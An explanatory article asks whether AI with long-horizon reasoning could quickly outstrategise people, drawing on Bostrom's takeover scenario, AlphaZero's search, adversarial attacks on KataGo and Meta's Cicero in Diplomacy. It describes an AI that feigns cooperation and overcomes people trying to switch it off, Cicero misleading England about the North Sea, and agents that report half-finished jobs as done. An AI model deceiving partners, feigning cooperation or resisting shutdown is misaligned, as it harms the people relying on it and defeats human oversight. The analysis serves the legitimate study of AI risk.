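# Could AI systems with long-horizon reasoning rapidly outstrategise human planners?

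## Planning, strategy and three meanings of "rapidly"

Long-horizon reasoning is an AI system's ability to pursue a goal through many steps when the payoff comes late. Researchers who study the risks of AI ask whether systems with this ability could become better strategists than people, and whether that could happen too fast for people to respond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), years before any language model could carry out a long task. In this debate, "planning", "reasoning" and especially "rapidly" each refer to several things, and one can occur without the others.

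### Planning, strategy and horizon

A Danish bicycle maker that wants to sell in Poland could open shops, sign up a distributor or buy a local brand. Each choice leads to others. Using a distributor, for example, requires stock, which requires a warehouse, which requires a loan. Planning is choosing a sequence of actions by working out where each would lead. A strategy is a plan made in a setting where other agents respond to it, so actions that would work well if nobody reacted can fail badly against a rival who anticipates them. The Polish market leader may cut its prices when the Danish company arrives, and the distributor may hold out for exclusive rights once it learns that the company has already leased the warehouse.

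The horizon is how far ahead a planner must look before anyone can tell how the plan turned out. For the bicycles that might be two years, or several hundred decisions. Time and steps can differ widely as measures. A game of speed chess involves dozens of moves in a few minutes, while signing a thirty-year lease is a single step that binds a firm for decades. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents, counts steps and treats the horizon as a property of the task, regardless of who attempts it. It also requires a task to have a checkable criterion of completion, which fixing a reported software fault has but "Succeed in Poland" barely does.

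An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps with tools and sees the results of its actions. People who talk loosely about "long" tasks for agents confuse the horizon with context length and long-term memory, which Chen and colleagues treat separately. Context length is how much text a model can take in at once. Long-term memory is whether information from one step or session remains available in a later one. An agent with a short context could run the whole Polish launch if the software around it kept summarising the record, though a summary might omit an important detail. A model that can read all of Polish company law at once still lacks long-term memory if its next session starts blank. An assistant that remembers that the boss likes one-page memos has long-term memory, even if it has never worked on a long task. A model's ability to accept longer documents is therefore weak evidence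 that it plans further ahead.

The "gap" in the survey's title is between how well a model performs a single step and how reliably an agent built on that model completes long tasks. Agents lose track of earlier decisions, report half-finished jobs as done, or drift away from the goal. Chen and colleagues trace much of this to the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, its memory and its chances to retry. The same model in a better harness completes measurably longer tasks. Planning ability can therefore rise without anyone training a new model, which makes it harder to forecast.

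### Fast judgement and slow reasoning

In *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes two ways people reach an answer. System 1 works automatically, quickly and with little effort, as when someone sees at a glance that a woman in a photograph is angry. System 2 is deliberate and demands attention. To multiply 17 by 24, most people have to recall the procedure from school and hold the partial results in mind until they reach 408. Fast thinking can also be skilled, because long practice can make a difficult skill automatic, and Kahneman's list of System 1 activities includes a chess master finding a strong move. In a talk, *Two Systems in the Mind* (2012), he even claimed that every move that comes to a master's mind is a strong one.

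AI researchers took up the distinction early. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) traces it from the psychologists Wason and Evans to the argument that human-level AI needs both quick pattern matching and deliberate reasoning. In a language model, the nearest thing to System 1, or fast judgement, is an immediate answer. The network takes in the text, makes a single pass of arithmetic through its layers, and produces the next fragment of a word, without searching or writing out intermediate steps.

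Slow reasoning uses more computation to get a better answer, and it comes in two main forms. In search, a program tries out possible actions, works out the replies to each, scores the resulting situations and picks the action that leads to the best one. In a written chain of thought, a language model writes intermediate steps, and each step becomes part of the input for the next pass. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a model can write "17 times 20 is 340, 17 times 4 is 68" and then add the two results, instead of having to produce 408 in one step.

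The analogy is useful but easy to take too literally. Kahneman called the two systems "fictitious characters" with no distinct location in the brain, and *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory* (2026) records a proposal among psychologists to drop the word "system". For AI, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) describes the parallel as functional rather than mechanistic. The parallel concerns how a model behaves under different settings and doesn't imply that it contains two separate mechanisms, since one network can produce both the instant answer and the chain of thought.

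The handover between the two also works differently. In people, on Kahneman's account, System 1 is always running and calls on System 2 when something surprising happens. With a language model, a user or developer typically sets the amount of reasoning in advance, anywhere from none to high. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) adds that a reasoning model deliberates when someone queries it and does not keep thinking between queries. The Danish manager may wake at night with a doubt about the distributor, but a model won't return to the question unless the harness prompts it to.

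Slower reasoning is not always better. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares the fast and slow modes on theory-of-mind tasks, which test whether a model can work out what other people believe and want. Neither mode was sufficient on every task, and an ordinary model told to think step by step could beat one specially trained to reason. The ordinary model also wrote out its steps, so the result doesn't show that intuition alone is better. But strategy depends heavily on understanding other people, and the model trained to deliberate was sometimes worse at it.

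### How models learn to reason

Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while answering, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Someone who wants a better plan from a finished model can let it write a longer chain of thought or search more branches, but this takes more time and money. The strength of an AI planner therefore depends on how much test-time compute it is given.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring procedure rates them, and training shifts the model towards those that scored highly. A reasoning model is a language model trained this way to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Earlier models deliberated only when prompted to, but in reasoning models deliberation is, as *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* puts it, a learned disposition.

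Reinforcement learning needs a way to score a model's answers, which is why verifiable tasks matter so much. A computer can check the results of these tasks quickly and automatically, for example by running tests on a program. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in all major general-purpose models, and the models have improved most on complex problems with easily verifiable answers.

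Entering the Polish market is close to the opposite kind of problem. The company gets only one result, after two years. Luck and exchange rates make that result hard to interpret, and nobody can rerun the launch with a different distributor. Chen and colleagues found the same difficulty across the field, with a learner getting less and less information from a single pass or fail at the end as the horizon grows. Researchers respond by rewarding intermediate steps, but then somebody has to decide which steps are good. If the people who train an agent and the people who test it share a mistaken idea of progress, the agent will look better than it is.

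Sceptics about a rapid overtaking can rely heavily on this point. The other side can reply that habits learned on mathematics and code, such as splitting up a problem and backing out of dead ends, may carry over to strategy, and that games and simulations can supply quick scores for strategic play. Which side is right is an empirical question that the definitions do not settle.

### Strategising as a superpower

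Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: strategising, intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence), social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He defined strategising as the planning, forecasting, prioritising and analysis that give an agent the best chance of reaching a distant goal, and *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) uses nearly the same definition. Whether an AI has this superpower depends on its skill relative to its rivals. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, sets the threshold for all six at substantially exceeding the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, which is far higher than beating one expert or one ministry.

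Bostrom thought strategising mattered because it helps an AI overcome intelligent opposition, including from people who want to switch it off. It could also help the AI gain the other powers. For example, an AI that was good at strategy but mediocre at programming might get human researchers to focus on improving it. In his takeover scenario, the AI makes a robust long-term plan while pretending to cooperate.

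Bostrom also suspected that strategy might be a field where having more minds cannot make up for having less able ones. A large organisation does well on problems that it can divide into parts and check separately. Some strategic problems have too many interdependencies for that, so one much better mind might solve problems that any number of ordinary minds could not. The lack of checkable parts also makes it hard to train AI systems in strategy. If Bostrom was right, even a large organisation would struggle to match a system that had learned the skill.

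In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the inference from intelligence to power. Bostrom had argued that humans became dominant because their mental faculties were slightly greater than those of other animals. Davis answered that brains had grown much more before humans appeared without any such effect, and asked whether a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse. His objection allows that an AI could be the better strategist, but denies that better strategy must bring proportionally more power. Bostrom's comparison with animals is weak evidence that it must. One participant in the reading group suggested that human power may owe more to storing and passing on knowledge than to general intelligence. That would not be very reassuring, since knowledge stored in software can be copied.

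### What "rapidly" can mean

People who argue over whether AI will rapidly outstrategise humans may mean different things by "rapidly". One meaning is that an AI thinks faster than people within a single contest. *Superintelligence 5*, another guide from the same reading group, gives Bostrom's figure that digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons. But fast components do not guarantee fast thought, because a reasoning model that writes pages before it answers can take longer than a chess master who sees the move at once. An AI can also be fast within a contest without improving over time. A chess program that nobody has updated for ten years still replies almost instantly, but it gives governments no reason to act quickly.

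Another claim is that planning ability grows quickly from year to year. Suppose each new model could plan market entries twice as long as the last one, but took a fortnight to produce a plan that consultants also deliver in a fortnight. Ability would be growing quickly even though the planning itself was no faster than a human's, and if every model came with a year's notice, regulators and competitors might well keep up. The usual measure of such growth is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI system is predicted to succeed half the time.

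The claim that worries people most is that growth could be too sudden for institutions to respond. This depends as much on the institutions as on the AI. A company could improve a planning system slowly and privately for eight years, then release it in a single day. Every regulator would face eight years of change at once, even though the system thinks no faster than a person and improved only modestly each year. A milder case has already happened. The *Transformer* article reports that AI was changing too fast for the yearly report its writers produce.

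Bostrom called the most extreme version takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, long enough to train new experts and negotiate treaties. A moderate takeoff would last months or years, so people could use existing institutions but would have little time to build new ones. A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days, so only preparations already in place would help. Speed mattered to Bostrom because he thought a fast or moderate takeoff would probably give one project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

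### People with AI tools of their own

"Better than people" is also ambiguous. A chess program that beats every grandmaster may only draw against a grandmaster consulting a copy of the same program. Bostrom uses both standards in his book. His human baseline for the start of a takeoff is an adult with the technological aids of about 2014, but he measures an AI's superpowers against the rest of civilisation at the time, including other AI systems. An AI could far exceed the first standard and still fall well short of the second.

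The difference affects predictions that people have made. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections. They were most confident that it would not outperform teams of people with simple automated tools. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, counts their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. Testing the strong form of the forecasting prediction, though, requires comparing AI with a team that has such tools, because a win over lone forecasters would not refute it.

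In a conflict, people's AI tools could matter more than their own abilities. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, a philosophical study of what an AI seizure of power would involve, Bales (2024) points out that humans resisting a hostile system would use whatever AI systems they controlled. Even weaker systems might narrow the gap in ability, and if several strong systems were competing, people might ally with some against others. An AI that weighed those risks might prefer trade to force. This argument assumes that people would still control their own systems when the conflict began and would have time to use them.

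## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: trained intuition combined with search

Board games are the clearest case of machines outstrategising people, and one of the few fields in which researchers have measured fast judgement and slow reasoning separately in the same program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and try to finish with more territory. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo learned at first from records of human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert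 et al., 2018) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero.

### From a first guess to a searched move

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes in a board position and produces two outputs in a single pass. The policy is a list of probabilities, one for each legal move, that serves as a guess about which moves are worth considering. The value is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates who will win. Older versions of AlphaGo had separate networks for policy and value, and merging them made the program much stronger.

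A program that always played the policy's favourite move would be using fast judgement alone. Slow reasoning comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each new position takes one simulation:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the tree, choosing each one by the rule below, until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain.
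2. The network evaluates the new position once, and the program stores the policy's probabilities for the moves that lead on from it.
3. The program carries the value back along the path. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its average value changes to include the new result.

The name "Monte Carlo" dates from older programs, which played each simulation to the end of the game with quick, partly random moves. AlphaGo Zero uses the value output instead.

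On the way down, the program always takes the move *a* with the highest score:

score(*a*) = Q(*a*) + c × P(*a*) × √N ÷ (1 + n(*a*))

Q(*a*) is the average value, for the player choosing, of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move *a*. P(*a*) is the policy's probability for the move. n(*a*) is the number of simulations that have gone through it, N is the total for all moves from the same position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rates highly but few simulations have tried, and it shrinks as more simulations try the move.

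In an invented position with two legal moves, the policy gives A 70% and B 30%. We set c to 1 and count all values from the point of view of the player to move.

| Simulation | Visits so far (A, B) | Score of A | Score of B | Move followed | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.2 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.55 | 0.30 | A | −0.8 |
| 3 | 2, 0 | 0.03 | 0.42 | B | +0.4 |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 0.10 | 0.66 | B | +0.2 |
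| 5 | 2, 2 | 0.17 | 0.50 | B | +0.3 |

Before the first simulation, both moves score zero, and the example breaks the tie in favour of the policy's preferred move, A. Before the second, A scores its average of 0.2 plus a bonus of 0.7 × √1 ÷ 2 = 0.35, and B scores only its bonus of 0.3, so the program follows A again. The position after A is already in the tree, so this simulation goes one move deeper, to the opponent's most likely reply, where the value is −0.8. A's average drops to −0.3. Its bonus is now 0.7 × √2 ÷ 3 = 0.33, for a total of 0.03, which puts it behind B.

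After five simulations, A has two visits and B has three. In a serious game the program plays the most visited move, which is B. The network initially gave A 70%, but after a very small search found one good reply, B has 60% of the visits. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

### Search teaches the network

The training loop uses the search as a teacher. For each position in a game against itself, the program records the share of visits that each move received (40% and 60% in the example) and, once the game is over, who won. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

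(z − v)² − Σ π(*a*) log p(*a*)

Here z is +1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost, v is the network's value for the position, π(*a*) is the share of visits that the search gave to move *a*, and p(*a*) is the policy's probability for it. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large network weights.) The first term moves the value towards the game's result, and the second moves the policy towards the search's visit shares. The next time a similar position comes up, the network suggests B sooner, so the search can use its simulations to check B for possible flaws. Google DeepMind (2017) described the program as becoming "its own teacher". Each round consisted of 25,000 games, and a new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games. AlphaZero skipped this test and updated its network continuously.

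Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it Expert Iteration. They took the idea from dual-process psychology. A good human player uses intuition to pick out the lines worth analysing, and the analysis gradually improves the intuition, which makes later analysis stronger. In their version, a neural network (the apprentice) learns to imitate a tree search (the expert), and the improved network then makes the search stronger.

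Anthony and colleagues also explained what limits the loop. In one round, the apprentice can become no better than the expert it copies, so progress depends on how much search improves on the network's first guess and how much of that improvement the network learns. If search found nothing new in a game, the network would learn nothing about choosing moves. In Hex, where players race to connect opposite sides of a board, the limit was far off. Networks from late in training had learned to make quickly the judgements that once needed slow search, and without searching they comfortably beat full searches from earlier in the same run.

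The loop also reduces a problem that Chen and colleagues found in agents with long tasks, where a single pass or fail at the end gives the learner very little to learn from. Search gives the learner something to learn from at every move. Anthony and colleagues found that their method produced stronger players sooner than a standard method that learned only from final results, and that it improved steadily from round to round.

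### How much search adds

The Elo scale turns differences in playing strength into expected results. A player with a lead of D points should win a share of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the games, so a lead of 200 points means about three wins in four, and 400 points about ten in eleven. (The AlphaGo Zero paper prints its formula with *e* in place of 10, but its own rule of thumb, 75% for 200 points, fits only base 10.)

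Silver and colleagues rated several programs in a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. The full AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185, while the same network without search, always playing the policy's first choice, reached 3,055. That gap of 2,130 points corresponds to odds of about 210,000 to 1 that the full program would win. Nobody played enough games to observe such odds, so the figure is best read as meaning that it would win practically always. Predictions from smaller gaps hold up well in practice. AlphaGo Zero's rating was 327 points above that of AlphaGo Master, a sister program that had learned partly from human games. That lead implies 87 wins in 100, and AlphaGo Zero won a match with longer thinking times 89 to 11.

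The raw network was also strong without search. Its Elo rating of 3,055 was close to the 3,144 of the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui using search on 176 graphics processors. With search, it reached a level that the blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts more than 1,500 points above the best human players.

In chess the measured gap is smaller. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, rated AlphaZero at 1,777 when it played from its policy alone, 1,992 when it chose moves by the value output alone, and 2,470 with a search of 400 simulations per move. The smaller gap doesn't show that search matters less in chess, because 400 simulations is a shallow search and the frequent draws in high-level chess reduce rating differences.

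### Hours of training, and what the hours leave out

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and 29 million games, and produced the program rated 5,185. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within the first day.

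AlphaZero took even less time. According to Silver and colleagues, it overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training, the champion shogi program Elmo after 2 hours, and the Go program that had beaten Lee Sedol after 30 hours.

These hours, often quoted as evidence of how suddenly an AI could overtake humans, depended heavily on hardware. During training, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated AlphaZero's practice games, so four hours of chess comes to 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip. Go took the equivalent of 17 years. The hours also exclude the research that produced the algorithm. The time between DeepMind's results is a better guide to whether institutions could keep up. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui five months before it beat one of the world's best players, and the rating of DeepMind's best program rose by about 2,000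 points in the two years between the Fan Hui match and the publication of AlphaGo Zero. That is still fast, since an institution that met twice a year would have had at most one meeting between the two matches.

### Paying in training or paying at the board

A program can become stronger through a better network or a longer search, and researchers have measured how the two compare in games. Anthony and colleagues found that a Hex tree search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without the network, although the network doubled the time each simulation took. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56%. AlphaZero shows the same effect at full scale. It examined 60,000 chess positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, yet won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It still came out ahead with a tenth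 of Stockfish's thinking time.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training computation can replace computation during play. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions, and played them against each other. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation allowed about a fifteenfold cut in computation during play, until there was no search left to cut. This surprised Jones, who had expected a given improvement to take much less computation during play than in training. The difference, he explains, is that search only has to solve the current position, whereas training has to improve the network for every position it might meet. But training happens once, while search is repeated for every move. A developer who expects to run a system millions of times therefore has good reason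 to use more computation in training, while someone who needs one excellent plan from a finished system can use more search.

Jones also found that strength rose smoothly as computation grew, with no jump that suggested a program had acquired a decisive insight. A program with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises similar curves for Connect Four and another board game, Pentago. Ratings rise with the logarithm of computation, so each equal gain in rating requires multiplying computation by the same factor. Harder problems also need disproportionately more computation. In Hex, the amount needed for perfect play grew sevenfold each time the board gained one row and column. On these curves, a sudden leap in strength would need either a sudden leap in computation or a better algorithm, and AlphaGo Zero showed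 that better algorithms do appear.

Ruoss and colleagues tested how far training can replace search in chess. They took 10 million human games, had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, and trained a network of 270 million parameters on the resulting 15 billion estimates. The program evaluates each legal move once and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It earned a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Virtually every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the rating.

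Against other programs, though, its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons: humans resign lost games that computers play on, the two pools of players may not have comparable ratings, and computers may punish the network's occasional tactical slips more severely. The first reason matters most for planning, because it suggests that a network can evaluate positions well and still fail to carry a plan through. The network evaluates each position afresh, with no record of any earlier plan, so in an overwhelmingly won position it might start one winning manoeuvre, switch to another on the next move, and drift into a draw. The researchers worked around this by letting Stockfish pick the move when all the leading options looked won.

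The network also scored well below its teacher in the tournament, at 2,299 against 2,711. A program that imitates a fixed teacher is unlikely to overtake it. The search-and-imitate loop avoids this limit because its teacher improves along with the network being trained.

Later networks that play without search have narrowed the gap to engines that search, but have not closed it. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network designed by the volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source descendant of AlphaZero. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that it beats theirs at similar size while using less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a later Leela network that plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone, without search. The top engines still search, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*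 (2026) gives their April 2026 ratings as 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, now uses a small, fast neural network to evaluate positions, so it also combines trained judgement with search, though in a different balance.

### Beyond the board

Tree search works in Go because the program has the exact rules and can compute the position that follows from any move. Silver and colleagues list these rules among the few pieces of knowledge they built into AlphaGo Zero, along with the way to score a finished game. The program can also return to an earlier position as often as it needs to, play millions of games, and determine the winner at the end of each one.

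The Danish bicycle maker entering Poland has none of this. If one launch takes two years, 29 million launches in a row would take 58 million years. A machine would have to practise in a simulated market, and it would learn the simulation's mistakes as thoroughly as everything else. Search makes this worse, because a program that looks for the highest-scoring plan will tend to find plans that the simulation scores too high.

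Some of the conditions are less strict than they look. Hidden information, for instance, rules out AlphaZero's exact method but not superhuman play. Other learning methods have beaten professional poker players, and researchers have scaled up related ones to Stratego, where players can't see the identities of enemy pieces. The loop should work far better on tasks with verifiable results, such as programming and formal mathematics, than on marketing or diplomacy. Sceptics doubt that chess-like strategy carries over to the wider world at all. General ability did not quickly produce chess skill either. As of April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported no known language model that had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words.

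### Superhuman programs that people can beat

Unlimited self-play has a drawback even in Go, because the program only meets opponents that play as it does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. These programs practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

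The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game early, while KataGo was behind on points under the scoring rules in use. This worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it. The researchers then trained a second attacker against the corrected program. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. With 4,096 simulations per move, which already makes it much stronger than any human, KataGo lost 97% of the games. With ten million, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of a smaller set of 50. More search helped, but it relied on a value output that was badly wrong about rings.

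The attacker is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A single Elo number can't represent this circular pattern, which is a good reason for caution about the enormous odds that Elo gaps imply. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned the trick without computer help. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server under standard conditions. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone.

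KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After further training against the patched KataGo, it won 47% of games against 4,096 simulations per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more systematically:

- Later versions of KataGo had more than twice as much practice on ring positions. A new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 simulations, and *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research institute FAR.AI, adds that this fell to 27% at 65,536. Another attacker won 56% at that higher setting against a version from May 2024. A different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, also worked at lower settings.
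- Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence produced a program that beat all the earlier attackers. The last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. A fresh one, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096.
- Replacing the network's architecture with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, made little difference. The new program lost 78% of its games to an attacker fine-tuned against it.

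The last result suggests that the fault lies in training by self-play, or in deep learning generally, rather than in one type of network. The defences made attacks take more compute. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack takes little compute, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the vulnerability, although in their experiments attackers could always find a new one.

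This is only somewhat encouraging for people facing a superhuman strategist. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness. A machine found it, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation and as many practice games as it needed against an opponent that never changed. Once people knew the trick, they could use it against other top Go programs whose networks they could not inspect. Defenders with a copy of a hostile system could look for its blind spots in the same way, but this would be much harder without a copy or against a system that learns during the contest.

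## Cicero and later language models in strategy games

Unlike Go, Diplomacy is a board game that hardly anyone can win without help from other players. It is set in Europe before the First World War, and each of the seven players commands a great power. The first to hold 18 of the 34 supply centres on the map wins. Before each turn the players negotiate, mostly in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. The game has no dice, and players are free to break their promises.

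All units are equally strong, so an attack on an occupied province fails unless another unit supports it, and that unit often belongs to someone else. Suppose France has an army in Burgundy and wants Belgium, which an English army holds. The French attack would succeed with support from the German army in the Ruhr. But Germany could promise that support and then use that army to help a second German army, in Munich, drive the French out of Burgundy. France would learn of this only when everyone reveals their orders. To play well, the French player needs a good idea of what the German player wants and believes, which the position of the pieces does not show.

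### How Cicero chose a move and a message

Meta's program Cicero was the first to play this game at a human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). It joined a planner to a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The training data came from the website webDiplomacy and included about 40,000 human games with messages. On each turn, Cicero worked roughly like this:

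1. A model trained to imitate people read the board and Cicero's conversations, and estimated how likely each player was to make each move.
2. The planner adjusted these estimates, assuming that players lean towards moves that pay off but don't stray far from ordinary human play.
3. Cicero picked the move that did best against the adjusted predictions, with a penalty for moves that didn't fit the conversations so far.
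4. That move, plus a move that Cicero wanted from the player it was writing to, formed its intent. The language model wrote a message to fit the intent.
5. Filters discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the intent or would have hurt Cicero's position.

Replies from the other players changed the estimates in step 1, so Cicero kept replanning until the deadline.

The adjustment in step 2 gives each possible move *a* a probability proportional to

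τ(*a*) × exp(Q(*a*) ÷ λ)

Here τ(*a*) is the imitation model's probability for the move, Q(*a*) is the player's expected payoff from it, and λ sets how closely the planner follows human habits. Each player's payoff depends on what the others do, so the planner repeats the calculation many times for every player.

In an invented numerical version of the earlier German example, the imitation model gives an 80% chance that Germany keeps its promise and a 20% chance that it attacks Burgundy. Keeping the promise is worth 0.2 to Germany and breaking it is worth 0.3. If λ is 0.1, the two weights are 0.8 × e² ≈ 5.9 and 0.2 × e³ ≈ 4.0, so the predicted chance of betrayal rises to about 40%. If λ is 0.02, it rises to 97%, because the planner assumes Germany chooses almost entirely by payoff. If λ is 1, it rises only to 22%.

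### Why self-play fails with human partners

AlphaZero learned without any human games, but Cicero needed them because it plays Diplomacy, where seven players depend on allies. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy that cannot lose on average whatever the opponent does. Self-play can in principle approach that strategy, though the ring attack on KataGo shows that it can fall short in practice. No strategy is safe in this way in Diplomacy. Copies of a program that practise together also settle on their own conventions, which only work among players who share them, so a program trained this way can play well with its copies and badly with people.

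Meta's researchers had already run into this problem. One of their self-play programs was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people, because it did not play the way potential allies expected.

Copying people has a different weakness. In human games, a player who receives a message such as "glad you agreed to leave Paris" usually does leave Paris, so a program that only imitates can learn to leave whenever it receives that message. Cicero's planner protected against this by checking whether the move was good.

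### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. An equal split among seven players would give each about 14%. Meta reported that Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Cicero's result is strong, but its margin over its opponents was much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's. The league included casual players, and short rounds probably suit a program that can write to six people at once. Anonymity also helped, since players who knew which power was the machine might have allied against it.

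Cicero's skill also depended little on long-term planning in its dealings with people. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that it judged messages by their effect on the current turn, with no model of how they might affect a relationship later in the game. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues had people play two dozen further games with Cicero. It consistently outplayed them through tactics but was weak at persuasion and deception. These findings can support either side of the debate over whether machines could outstrategise people, since Cicero won without mastering the human side of the game.

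### Did Cicero deceive its partners?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. They reasoned that each message had to fit the moves Cicero was planning at the time, so if it later attacked an ally, it had changed its plan in the meantime.

Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI deception*, examined the game records and disagreed. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then assured England that it would help defend the North Sea, and afterwards told Germany that it was ready to attack. In another game, after a ten-minute server failure, Cicero explained its absence to a player by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

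The girlfriend remark probably just imitates how people chat on webDiplomacy. The North Sea episode is harder to excuse. The filters compared messages with planned moves, and a loose pledge of protection contains little to compare. The planner was also not bound by earlier promises when it found a better move. The two camps partly disagree about what "deception" means. If it requires an intention to mislead at the moment of writing, Meta's researchers had built Cicero to avoid it, with some lapses. If it is enough that a system regularly creates false beliefs and profits from them, Cicero deceived people. The second definition is more useful to the person playing England, because they lose the North Sea whether or not Cicero intended to mislead them.

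### General models at the same board

Cicero could only play Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested general-purpose language models with no training for the game. Each model played France in 20 games with three rounds of negotiation per turn, against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Larger models generally scored higher, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 scored highest. The models had error rates of 6 to 14%, which the paper attributes to the lack of fine-tuning for Diplomacy.

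The model o3 usually built up a large military while staying on good terms with the other players. This is valuable in Diplomacy because the strongest power normally attracts a coalition against it. Kimi-K2 did well without being nearly as popular. But the opponents were six copies of a small model, which are easy to fool, and no people played in these games, so the scores can't be compared with Cicero's. The models tested also date from mid-2025. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that much of the work on language models in negotiation focuses on who won and underexplores the dialogue. A high score may therefore reflect good tactics and mediocre diplomacy, as it did with Cicero.

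### Civilization, StarCraft and the causes of bad play

A language model may play badly because it plans badly, or because it misreads the map, loses track of its notes or has trouble using the controls. Researchers can separate these causes with an ablation, removing one component of a system and measuring what changes.

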